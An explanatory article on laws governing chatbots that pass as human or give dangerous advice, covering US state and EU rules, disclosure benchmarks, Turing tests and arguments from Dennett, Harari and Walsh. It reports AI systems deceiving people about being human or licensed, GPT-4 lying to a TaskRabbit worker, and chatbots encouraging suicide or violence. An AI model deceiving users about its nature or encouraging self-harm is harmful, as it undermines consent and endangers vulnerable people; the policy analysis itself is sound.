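# Legal restrictions on AI chatbots that pose as people or give dangerous advice

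## What the restrictions cover and how they came about

Chatbots are programs that hold a conversation in text or speech and compose their replies with a language model. Some are general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use for anything from recipes to tax forms. Others are companion chatbots, which keep up a personal relationship with the user as a friend, a partner or a character from a television series. Chatbots sometimes pass as human beings or licensed professionals, and sometimes give advice that can injure or kill. Lawmakers, mostly in American states, have passed laws about both problems since 2018, and much faster since 2025. The legal duty usually falls on the company that develops a chatbot or offers it to the public, known as the provider or, in some statutes, the operator.

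Governments and injured people have four legal tools. Most of the new restrictions are statutes, which are laws passed by a legislature. Regulators' rules fill in the details that statutes leave open. Consumer-protection law forbids businesses to deceive or mistreat their customers, whatever the product, so it applied to chatbots even before there were laws specifically about them. Tort law lets an injured person or a bereaved family sue for compensation.

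### How chatbots produce such replies

A developer first trains a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, including news articles, short stories and arguments on web forums. The model answers a user's question in the same way, generating a fragment of a word at a time, so nobody writes its replies in advance. Before release, the developer trains the model further, in a stage called post-training, to reply like a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post for the AI company Anthropic, describes that assistant as a character the model has learned to play. On this account, the assistant sometimes claims to have a human body because many of the characters in the training text are people. One Claude model, which was running a small vending-machine business, told a customer it would deliver an order in person, wearing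 a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour their account explains, but it fits claims like this one well.

Harmful recommendations can arise by the same route. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used measurements taken inside three freely downloadable models to track how far they moved from their default assistant character during a conversation. Coding and how-to questions kept the models in role, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own workings pulled them out of it. In one exchange with a user in distress, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. The users were simulated and the models were not the leading commercial ones, so the experiment shows that this drift can happen, but not how often it does in practice. If it also happens in commercial products,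 the people whom a bad reply can hurt most are among the most likely to get one.

### How far a provider can steer them

A provider can change how its chatbot behaves in three main ways. Training shapes how the chatbot tends to respond. Instructions give it a name, a job and a manner, usually through a system prompt. The provider or its business customer places this text before the conversation, and users do not normally see it. Filters are separate programs that check messages and replies, and block or replace unacceptable ones.

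Training makes a large difference to how often chatbots admit to being AI, so providers can evidently make honest answers much more common. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected questions that people would ask to find out whether they were talking to a machine. It put the direct ones, like "Are you a bot?", to 17 text models, each assigned a role such as a bank's customer-service agent. The share of replies that acknowledged being an AI ranged from 8% to 92%, depending on the model. The rate was 13% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 86% for its later GPT-5.1.

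When the researchers gave the best-scoring models a single instruction never to say that they were AI, disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from close to 90%, with no role assigned, to below 5%. Anthropic's published principles for Claude let a business give the chatbot a new name and personality, but not have it claim to be human when someone "directly and sincerely" asks. The results conflict with this rule less than they appear to, because *RealityTest* counts an evasive reply as a failure to disclose even if the chatbot never claims to be human, though such a reply still leaves the user not knowing whether they are talking to an AI.

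Chatbots often fail to disclose that they are AI even when no one intends them to hide it. In an earlier test from the same institute, *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) found that assigning a plain role ("You are female called Jane who is 20 years old") could cut disclosure from almost 100% to under 50% in most of the text models. One model replied, "No, I'm Marcus—just a regular guy." When the researchers added a standing instruction to disclose if asked, the rate still stayed below 25% where a second instruction forbade disclosure. Updating a filter is quicker than retraining a model, but Gausen and colleagues warn that carefully worded messages can trick filters. Newer models have come out since both sets of tests, and the rates have probably changed.

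In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's written rules for its models, the company gives four reasons why its products do not fully follow those rules. Training can lag behind the latest version of the rules, it can accidentally teach the wrong thing, and it cannot cover every situation that arises in real use. What a model learns in one setting may also carry over to another in unintended ways. A provider can therefore make forbidden replies rare but cannot promise that they will never occur. Much of the argument about how to word these laws is about whether a provider should be responsible for the reply itself or only for failing to take precautions.

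### What counts as impersonation, and as dangerous advice

Impersonation here means that a chatbot presents itself as a human, or as a human member of a profession, to someone who may believe it. This excludes role-play in which the user knows the character is fictional, such as a scene the user requested with a pirate captain.

A chatbot that poses as a person misleads users about what they are talking to. *RealityTest* surveyed 503 UK adults and found that 62.6% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, mostly in customer service. Dating sites and financial scams came up far less often, but more is at stake in those cases.

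A chatbot that poses as a professional also implies that it has training, a licence and someone to complain to. Labelling it "AI" does not fully correct that impression, since a user may know that a therapist is software and still assume that some authority has approved it to treat patients. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested sixteen freely downloadable models by giving them the role of neurosurgeon, financial advisor, classical musician or small business owner and asking how they had acquired their expertise. At least 99.8% of replies acknowledged being an AI when no role was assigned, compared with 36.2% across the four roles and 24.0% for the neurosurgeon. Some models described medical school and surgical residencies. The instructions assigned a human career (25 years of experience for the neurosurgeon), and the questions never directly asked whether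 the speaker was a machine. The lower rates therefore apply to models that someone has set up in such a role, and are little guide to how an assistant behaves without one. In a separate run with the neurosurgeon, adding one sentence that told the models to answer honestly about their true nature raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%, which still left a third of replies with no acknowledgement.

Impersonating a particular real person is a different wrong. When a swindler clones a daughter's voice to demand a ransom, the parents are mistaken about who is speaking. Fraud law and the laws protecting people's names and likenesses already cover this.

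Dangerous advice is an answer that creates a serious risk of physical or psychological injury if the user acts on it. Usually the user is the one in danger, as when the chatbot encourages self-harm, gets a dose of medicine wrong, suggests a hazardous mix of drugs, or agrees with a delusion and builds on it. In other cases the user wants to hurt somebody else and the chatbot helps. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) has separate rules for these, one against encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania and another against facilitating illicit behaviour. It prescribes sympathy and a crisis line number for a suicidal user, and a refusal for a user who wants to build a bomb.

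Under either rule, whether an answer is dangerous can depend on more than the wording of the question. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has lost a job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy rope. Giving this user directions to a hardware store counts as a violation, though it would be harmless for almost anyone else. In another, the model may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb as a geometry problem, but not for a user who has announced a plan to build one. Similarly, Anthropic notes that a list of household chemicals that are dangerous to mix is useful to a poisoner, but also to anyone cleaning a bathroom. A law that simply listed forbidden sentences would block this safety information while still allowing the directions to the hardware store.

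### From election bots to companion chatbots

California passed the first American law on the subject in September 2018, before today's chatbots existed. Its legislators had fake social-media accounts in mind. According to a legislative analysis of the bill cited in an article for ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers, Russian agents had posted more than 131,000 messages on Twitter, along with Facebook posts that reached 126 million users. The bill started out broad. The March 2018 version would have covered anyone who used an undisclosed bot intending to mislead people, and would have required online platforms to take reports of violations and act on them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1001* (2018).

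The text that became law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), is much narrower. It defines a "bot" as an online account that runs with little or no human action behind it. Using one is unlawful only if the person using it intends to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message and so bring about a sale or influence a vote. Clear and conspicuous disclosure is a complete defence, and platforms have no duties under the law, which took effect on 1 July 2019. The law fits later chatbots poorly. A companion chatbot that tells a lonely user it is a real woman is not being used to make a sale or influence a vote, and where the claim emerged from the model, as the blue blazer did, it is hard to find anyone who intended to mislead.

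The deaths of two teenagers who had used chatbots shifted the debate. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of confiding in a companion chatbot, and in January 2026 Google and the chatbot's provider, Character.AI, agreed to settle the resulting lawsuit, according to the ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous*. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips.

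New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026. Other states regulated professional practice or targeted specific harms, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*: Illinois and Nevada barred AI from practising therapy in 2025, and Texas outlawed AI systems intended to incite self-harm, violence or crime. The European Union had already put its own disclosure duty into its AI Act. President Trump, by contrast, signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Congress has passed no general law on chatbots.

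The order did not stop states from passing laws. Twelve had passed companion-chatbot laws by 1 September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by then. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect during 2027. Colorado's attorney general has already proposed rules to accompany that state's law. At least eight other state laws deal only with mental health chatbots.

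On 10 September California's governor signed a second chatbot law, named after Adam Raine and supported by OpenAI. In October eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). New York's governor signed a stricter law for minors on 28 October. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and prohibits twelve categories of chatbot feature, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

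Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Common Chatbot Provisions*, sort the contents of such bills into six groups. One of them, data protection, concerns neither impersonation nor dangerous advice. Another is age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or verifying whether a user is a minor, which mainly decides to whom the other duties apply. The remaining groups yield these duties:

| Duty | What it asks of the provider | Where it already exists |
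|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Tell users that they are dealing with an AI system | All twelve companion-chatbot laws |
| Ban on claiming to be human | Keep the chatbot from presenting itself as a person | Washington, for every user (from 2027); several other states, for minors |
| Ban on posing as a professional | Keep the chatbot from presenting itself as licensed or qualified ("holding out"), and in some states from doing the work at all | Illinois and Nevada, for therapy; Colorado, for further professions (from 2027) |
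| Crisis protocol | Detect signs of suicide or self-harm and direct the user to help | All twelve companion-chatbot laws |
| Duty to prevent dangerous answers | Take sensible precautions (a reasonable-measures duty) or never produce certain content (an output ban) | Texas, where someone intends the harm; New York, for minors (from 2027) |
| Liability after harm | Compensate people whom the chatbot's conduct has injured | Tort law; California's first companion law, which lets individuals sue (a private right of action) |

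## The case for and against forbidding chatbots to pass as human

A notice at the start of a chat may satisfy a duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine, but a ban on claiming to be human also requires the provider to keep the chatbot from saying it is a person later in the conversation. A computer scientist, a philosopher and a historian all called for such bans before most legislatures took up the subject. All three assumed that machines can fool people, which was doubtful when the first of them wrote but is now well established.

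### Whether people can tell the difference

The usual way to find out whether a machine can pass as human is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges text messages with hidden partners and tries to work out which is human. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each judge chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then pick the human. The judges knew that one of the two was a machine. A replication gave judges fifteen minutes. Nearly 500 people took part across the experiments, some of them students at UC San Diego and the rest paid participants from an online research platform.

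A judge who could not tell a machine from a person would pick the machine as the human half of the time. Three systems reached or passed that mark when given a suitable "persona" prompt, an instruction to adopt a human character and writing style. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time with the persona prompt and 36% without it. For Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the rates were 56% and 38%. Judges picked two comparison systems less often, GPT-4o 21% of the time and ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, 23%.

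With the right instructions, judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human nearly three times out of four. Bergen attributed this more to social behaviour than to knowledge, since the models made the kinds of mistakes people make. The prompt's large effect matters for the law because the most convincing chatbots were ones that somebody had set up to be convincing. A rule aimed at whoever writes the instructions would reach many of the chatbots that pass as human, but not all, since even without a persona both models fooled more than a third of the judges.

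These rates do not apply directly to ordinary life. The judges were on their guard, while a customer or a lonely person on a dating site may not be. However, the judges had only a few minutes, and someone who talks to a chatbot for months has many more chances to notice something odd.

Earlier models did less well. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a related imitation game, cites Jones and Bergen's finding that GPT-4, with its best prompt, passed in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for human participants. Their judges each talked to one partner at a time, so these figures are not strictly comparable with the later ones.

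More recent experiments with text had similar results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test in Finland, where the researchers expected the model to struggle with the language and local culture. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The judges could not reliably identify the machine, though there were too few games to rule out a small ability to do so. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups and all judged one another, and some models passed for human.

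Speech has been harder to fake. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best of the voice systems tested to be human 37.8% of the time in English and 36.6% in Chinese, compared with 86.7% and 70.0% for real speakers. The systems included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the gap has probably narrowed since.

### Counterfeit people

In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), an essay for The Atlantic, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the law should treat making fake people like counterfeiting money, which he said has been considered a very serious crime for as long as money has existed. *Dennett on AI*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the main steps of his argument. He wrote that anyone can now make a digital person who passes for real, and that this does enormous damage to trust even if people learn reliable ways to expose the fakes.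 He also argued that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that counterfeit people can exploit citizens' fears until those citizens accept policies that leave them open to more manipulation, or stop paying attention altogether. Dennett concluded that the law must forbid both creating counterfeit people and "passing along" those made by others.

Dennett also took his means of enforcement from banknotes. Most of the world's currencies carry the EURion constellation, a pattern that helps copying equipment recognise money. He wanted AI developers to build in a similar mark. Makers of phones, computers and televisions would install software that interrupted a fake with a warning. Anyone who disabled the marks would face "horrific penalties", and developers would be liable for any misuse of their products and "of the products of their products".

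The comparison with counterfeit money explains well how chatbots that pass as people damage trust. A forged note hurts people who never touch it, because shopkeepers start to doubt genuine notes. Similarly, a dating site full of chatbots hurts its real users, because nobody believes them any more. The comparison supports a ban on creating such chatbots less well. A forged banknote has hardly any honest use, while software that talks like a person can be a language tutor or a character in a game. Dennett's ban would cover these uses too, unless "counterfeit" means only software made to deceive. His watermark also suits pictures and video better than text chat, since anyone can retype a message.

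Some readers of Daily Nous thought that Dennett's own theory of mind, the "intentional stance", undercut his argument. The theory holds that a system has beliefs and desires to the extent that treating it as having them helps to predict what it does. These readers asked why a chatbot should count as counterfeit if it is useful to treat it as having a mind. Another reader answered that Dennett had never equated having beliefs with being a person. That seems right, and it means legislators don't have to decide whether chatbots have beliefs, since a chatbot that claims to be human makes a false claim either way.

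*Counterfeit digital persons* (Schliesser, 2023) called the essay alarmist and noted that it amplified concerns the historian Yuval Noah Harari had already raised. Harari also compares fake people with fake money, but he would leave the software legal. *Tech execs should face '20 years in jail'* (Mollman, 2023) reported that he told a United Nations summit in July 2023 that "you're not allowed to pass them in public as real people". He would welcome an AI doctor if patients knew it was not human. Harari suggested twenty years in prison for anyone who fakes people, and also for anyone who allows fake people on a platform "without taking effective countermeasures". The second offence amounts to a duty to take reasonable measures, with a severe penalty for failing to do so.

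Harari (2024) argues in *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?*, an essay for The New York Times, that democracies should ban bots that pretend to be human but allow those that identify themselves. He describes democracy as a conversation, which a country of millions can hold only through technology such as newspapers and radio. In his view, bots that pose as human spoil this conversation in a new way, because they can form intimate relationships with huge numbers of people and use that intimacy to sway them. He adds that people who argue politics with such a bot waste their time, since it can't be persuaded, and that everything they say helps it improve its arguments.

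Someone who argues with a paid human propagandist also suffers both losses, so the argument depends mainly on scale. One chatbot operator can run far more conversations than any staff of propagandists could. Scale is a serious reason for concern, but only one of Harari's three main examples involves a machine that posed as a person. In that example, GPT-4, during testing, contacted a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it said no and claimed to have a vision impairment.

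In the other two examples, the ban would have changed little. Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who lost his job after publicly claiming that the chatbot LaMDA was conscious, had been working on it and knew it was software. Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, had told his online girlfriend on Replika, an app whose characters are AI companions, that he planned to kill the Queen, and the chatbot had encouraged him. If a chatbot's power over people comes from intimacy, it can have that power even after disclosing that it is a chatbot.

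### The red flag

In *Turing's Red Flag*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2015) proposed a law for machines that act with some independence. He modeled it on a British statute of 1865 that required someone to walk in front of a motor vehicle with a red flag. Under his proposal, designers should make such a machine unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and it should identify itself at the start of any interaction.

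Walsh's reasons are practical. People may obey an impostor that imitates someone they trust. They may have accidents because they expect human abilities from a machine that lacks them. They may also grow attached to a machine or fall in love with it. He argues that a new technology is most dangerous while society is still getting used to it, so the public should have a warning in the meantime. He would extend the rule to dealings between machines, so that a car dealer's bot would have to identify itself as a bot to one sent to buy a car. In 2015, he thought that Apple's Siri already came close to a violation. When he asked whether it was a computer, it replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" its existential status.

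Walsh admits that the original red flag law was stricter than safety required and that the railways profited from it. Parliament dropped it in 1896, and he accepts that society might one day repeal his law too, once AI systems are normal. But the comparison understates his case. Pedestrians could see and hear a motor car without a flag, so experience could eventually replace the warning. Chatbots have become harder to recognise as they have become more common. People may grow more suspicious as they get used to chatbots, but they won't learn from this which of their correspondents are machines.

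### Consent under a mistake

Dennett and Harari worry mostly about the public, but another argument concerns the person being fooled. Someone who buys a product, confides a secret or starts a romance agrees to something, and the agreement is sound only if that person is not mistaken about anything that matters to the decision. Whether the other party is human matters enormously in a romance, and often in a sale, as when a friendly stranger recommends a face cream that she says cleared up her own skin. A buyer who mistakes a chatbot for that stranger has therefore not properly agreed to the purchase, even if the cream works and the buyer never learns the truth.

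This argument applies even if nobody lied. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, count deception among the basic harms that AI companions can do, and define it as a false belief produced by someone else's "willful misrepresentation". On that definition, the Claude model with the navy blazer may have deceived nobody, but the customer was still mistaken, and the mistake is enough to undermine consent. The argument therefore supports a duty on providers to prevent their chatbots from falsely claiming to be human, whether or not anyone intended the claims.

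The case for a ban is much weaker where mistaking a chatbot for a person doesn't affect the decision. In 2018 Google introduced Duplex, software that telephoned restaurants and hairdressers to make bookings and said "um" like a human caller. A receptionist who booked a table for two might resent learning that the caller was a machine, but would probably have accepted the booking anyway. A legislature could confine the ban to settings such as romance and sales. It could also forbid a false answer to a direct question in any setting, because people who ask whether they are talking to a machine have shown that it matters to them. Anthropic's rule for Claude, which applies when someone sincerely asks, follows the second approach.

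### Whether existing law is enough

If fraud and consumer-protection law already cover harmful lies, a general ban on chatbots passing as human would seem to add only a prohibition on harmless ones. Lamo and Calo (2019) make a careful version of this argument in *Regulating Bot Speech*. They note that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, had already won several lawsuits against companies that made predatory automated calls. They urge governments to use existing laws first and, where those fall short, to write rules for a particular kind of bot, in a particular setting, against a harm that the legislature has named. They oppose a blanket rule that every bot must always identify itself, but accept that disclosure may be reasonable for commercial bots.

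Existing law leaves gaps. Fraud law generally requires intent, which may be missing when a model makes a false claim that nobody told it to make. It also deals badly with losses other than money, such as a year spent in a romantic relationship with a chatbot that posed as a person. The damage to public debate that worries Harari is spread over so many people that no individual has much of a legal case. A ban would be most likely to change the behaviour of legitimate companies. It would add little protection against swindlers, because people who already break fraud law are unlikely to obey a disclosure rule, and they can run a freely downloadable model whose developer has no control over their instructions.

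A blanket rule would also forbid some worthwhile uses of bots. Lamo and Calo mention @MagicRealismBot, a Twitter account that posted ideas for strange stories and left readers to wonder whether a person was behind it. They also describe an experiment by the political scientist Kevin Munger, whose Twitter bots posed as white or black men and rebuked people who had used a racist slur. Rebukes from apparent white men with many followers reduced use of the slur most. Munger compared only bots that appeared human, so he did not measure how much less a labelled bot would have achieved. But he could hardly have labelled them, since he was studying how the rebuker's apparent identity changed the effect. An exemption for supervised research would meet this objection without weakening the rule much.

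Labels are also a poor remedy for some of the harms behind the calls for a ban. Lamo and Calo observe that thousands of bots can make a politician look popular or push a topic up a trending list even when each is identifiable as a bot, because the harm comes from their numbers. Labels might even make censorship easier. If software can tell machine speech from human speech, a platform could block all machine speech to save trouble, and so could a foreign government that dislikes what the bots post. The worry about censorship is stronger for social media accounts than for a chatbot that people open an app to use.

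Bots are also hard to define in law. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute warns that a definition based only on automation would cover holiday auto-replies, scheduled posts and the dictation software that some disabled people rely on. Statutes limited to software that uses a language model to converse avoid most of this. They still have trouble with mixtures of human and machine, a problem that Lamo and Calo noticed and set aside. For example, a man who has ChatGPT write his messages to a woman he is courting misleads her, but she is right to think there is a man at the other end.

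### The risk to anonymous people

Lamo and Calo's most troubling objection is that enforcing a bot law could expose anonymous human speakers. They imagine an anonymous Twitter account that keeps criticising local politicians. One of them, who is up for re-election, suspects that the account is a bot and complains to a prosecutor. To investigate, the prosecutor has to find out who runs it. If the critic turns out to be human, they have lost their anonymity without breaking any law. An official could use a bot law to identify a critic while claiming only to be looking for a bot. None of the bills and proposals that Lamo and Calo examined gave people a way to prove they were human without revealing their identity.

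In 2019, a person accused of being a bot could usually disprove it by holding a conversation. Lamo and Calo expected this to become harder, and it has. When Jones and Bergen's judges chose between a real person and GPT-4.5 with its persona, they picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Listeners in *Human or Machine?* did not accept real Chinese speakers as human 30% of the time. If ordinary people make this many mistakes, their accusation that somebody is a bot is weak evidence, and a fluent reply does not refute it.

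Lamo and Calo suggest that a platform or a trusted third party could certify that an account belongs to a human without publishing the person's name. They also suggest that the law could penalise people who make false reports to silence someone. A certificate would help only if prosecutors had to accept it, and getting one may require people to give up other personal data. Mollman notes that Worldcoin, a venture co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, offers proof of being human in return for an iris scan.

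The seriousness of the risk depends on whom the law binds. California's 2018 law applies to whoever uses the bot, so an investigation begins with an unknown account holder. The newer companion-chatbot laws bind providers. An official can establish that Replika's characters are software without unmasking anyone, and can open an account and ask them whether they are human. The risk remains serious when someone uses a general-purpose model to run accounts on a social network or a dating site, but people there also have good reason to expect a human and no easy way to check.

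### Characters the user asked for

Even Walsh accepts that a machine pretending to be human might make interactive fiction better and, more controversially, be a better companion for an elderly person. Ordinary role-play does not count as impersonation. The difficult case is an adult who knows that a character is artificial, tells the chatbot never to drop the act under any circumstances, and months later asks it, "Are you real?"

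When a user asks a role-play character whether it is human but still knows it is a chatbot, none of the arguments for a ban applies. The user's consent is not defective, and nobody mistakes a counterfeit person for a real one. The user wants the character to say yes, much as a theatregoer wants the actor playing Hamlet to stay in character. Banning every claim to be human would spoil the story without protecting anyone.

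People who understand how a chatbot works can still experience its actions as its own choices. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions, nine of whom described the companion as a romantic partner. These users understood the mechanisms they had set up, such as a timer that started the program while they were away, but they still experienced what it did next as its own choice. The researchers had looked for people in lasting relationships with their companions, so the interviews do not show how common this experience is.

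This doesn't mean that the women mistook their companions for human beings. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who wrote "I know this is an AI", and then worried about what would become of the companion if the conversations had to stop. Telling this user that the companion was software would have added nothing. The distress came from a sense of duty towards a character that seemed to have needs. Knox and colleagues list one possible cause of such harms as design that encourages users to suspend disbelief about a companion's emotions and desires. If that is the problem, a rule about what companions may claim to feel, or how they respond when a user wants to leave, would do more good than a ban on posing as human.

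The provider must still decide how the chatbot should answer. "Are you real?" may be a line in the story or a sincere question, and it is often impossible to tell which from the text alone. A workable rule would let the chatbot stay in character while giving the user a reliable way out of the story, such as a phrase that always ends it or a permanent label outside the conversation, though how much such labels achieve is a separate question. The chatbot should also drop the role when the user seems confused or distressed. It will sometimes misjudge this and interrupt a scene for no reason, but that does less harm than giving a false answer to someone who has lost track of what is true.

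A user who tells a chatbot to flirt as a human on a dating site cannot consent to the deception on behalf of the people who receive the messages. An instruction to stay in character also means little if the user cannot tell fiction from fact. Walsh worried about patients with dementia and about his five-year-old daughter, whose doll answered her questions through Siri. He was not sure she understood that the answers came from a smartphone.

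## Duties to tell users they are talking to a machine

A legislature has to decide several things before a provider can obey a duty to tell users they are talking to a machine. It must decide who is responsible for the notice, and whether the notice is due in every conversation or only where a user could be fooled. It must also decide when the notice appears, how often it is repeated, what form it takes and which chatbots are exempt. The European Union and the American states have made different choices on nearly all of these points, so two adults who have the same conversation with the same companion chatbot, one in Berlin and one in Los Angeles, may get quite different notices.

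### The European rule

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious (European Commission, *Article 50*). The article does not explain when this counts as obvious, or whether one notice is enough for a relationship that lasts a year. For that, providers have to turn to the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which came out less than two weeks before the duty began.

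The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the article. In July the European Commission had approved only a draft, which would apply once it was formally adopted, after all the translations were ready, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). By November the Commission's website offered the text in 23 languages. Providers are bound by the article whether or not the guidelines have been formally adopted.

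The duty applies to AI systems intended to interact directly with human beings. It does not cover an ordinary out-of-office reply, which follows a fixed rule and so is not an AI system. It also does not cover a spam filter, since nobody converses with it, or two programs that exchange data in the background, since neither is interacting with a human.

Most of the hard cases depend on whether the person is interacting directly with the AI. If a customer-service worker uses an AI tool to draft replies and then sends them, the customer is dealing with the worker, and no notice is required. The same reasoning applies to a man who has ChatGPT write his messages to a woman he is courting. But a company must still give notice even if a human could step in. Where AI and human replies alternate, the provider must disclose which ones come from the AI, unless a person has properly reviewed and sent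 them. A dating site with one person supervising a thousand flirting chatbots would still have to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

The duty also applies to providers outside the EU whose systems people use there, and to those who release their systems free of charge under open-source licences. It exempts systems that researchers build and use only for science, such as one designed to test whether people can tell a speaking machine from a human. This partly addresses the concern that disclosure laws would stop useful experiments. Police may use undercover chatbots if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, but a chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must identify itself as a machine.

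### When a machine is obvious

A provider that wants to skip the notice has to show that the interaction would be obviously artificial to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". EU consumer law has long used a similar standard, the average consumer, who is assumed to be fairly alert. The European Commission asks providers to first work out who is likely to use the system, including people it wasn't meant for, and then consider how much an average member of that audience would notice. If the audience includes children, elderly people or people with disabilities, the provider must assume that it will notice less.

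The exception applies only where there is "almost no doubt left". General awareness that chatbots exist is not enough, because people can still fail to recognise one. A provider also cannot rely on the exception if the system is open to the public and its nature would be less obvious to some vulnerable users. On a literal reading, ChatGPT needs a notice even though most of its users know it is a machine.

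The Commission's examples of obvious AI are narrow. They include a coding assistant available only to professional developers, an office assistant for trained staff, and a character in a single-player video game where no other human could be taking part. Neither a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal nor a chatbot on a consumer help desk qualifies.

This is a strict reading of an exception that Parliament and the member states wrote into the law, and a provider could reasonably argue in court that it leaves too little of the exception. Still, leaving a confused person to believe that a chatbot is human is worse than adding an unnecessary line to the screen. The case for strictness is weaker for repeated interruptions, which burden users more than a single label does.

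### What counts as a notice

The European Commission lets providers choose how to tell users they are talking to a machine, but considers several methods insufficient on their own. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough because users often don't read them, and neither is an invisible watermark, which only software can detect. "Services on this website use AI" doesn't identify which service, and "this system uses LLMs" describes the technology without telling an ordinary user that no human is replying. The word "assistant" is too vague because it could describe a person. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, also lists "I am a digital assistant" as insufficient.

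A chatbot can give acceptable notice by stating in its opening sentence that it is an AI system, or by keeping a label near the box where the user types. A voice system must say so aloud, because many callers would not understand a distinctive tone alone. If children may use the system, the wording must suit them. The system must give the notice by the first interaction, and at least once at the start of each session.

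The Commission thinks one prominent notice will usually be enough, and warns that too many can produce "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring messages that appear everywhere. It still expects periodic reminders to be necessary in riskier settings, though it sets no interval. These settings include companion chatbots, where users may become attached; systems that give financial, legal or health advice, where mistaking the chatbot for a person can do more damage; and long conversations with people in distress. AKOS only recommends repetition, especially for vulnerable users. If national authorities differ on this, a provider may be required to repeat the notice in one country but only encouraged to do so in another.

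Providers must also make sure that the chatbot discloses that it is a machine whenever a user asks, or when the conversation suggests that the user is becoming confused. This is probably the most useful part of the guidelines, because it applies throughout a long relationship as well as at the start. It has a weaker legal basis than the opening notice, though, because Article 50(1) contains no separate rule about questions. A provider could argue that the opening notice fulfilled its duty. The better reply is that the user is no longer informed if the chatbot later claims to be human.

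### Agents, and the people they act for

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks, such as booking a table or negotiating a purchase, often by contacting people who never chose to use it. The European Commission expects an agent to reveal that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. A provider that can't predict whom its agent will contact must build the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a human. At important steps, such as when it asks for authorisation, the agent should also identify itself to the person who gave it the task.

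Under these rules, Google's booking software Duplex would have to say that it is a machine and name the person it is booking for. The second requirement goes well beyond telling people that they are talking to a machine. Someone who makes a deal with an agent needs to know who will honour it, but a buyer may have honest reasons to stay anonymous during a negotiation, as human buyers who work through a broker sometimes do. Article 50(1) does not mention the agent's principal, so a legal challenge is likely to target this requirement.

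A provider that breaks the duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two figures, so one with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000. Because the maximum depends on turnover, a small company whose chatbot deceives many people faces a much lower maximum fine than a large company whose chatbot deceives a few. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to the authorities.

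### The American clauses

The New York State Senate's *Section 1702. Notifications* (2025), part of the state's AI companion law, requires that every user of an AI companion receive a clear and conspicuous notice, spoken or written, that they are not communicating with a human, even if the user was never in doubt. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though this opening notice is required only once a day. If the interaction continues, the notice must be repeated at least every three hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025).

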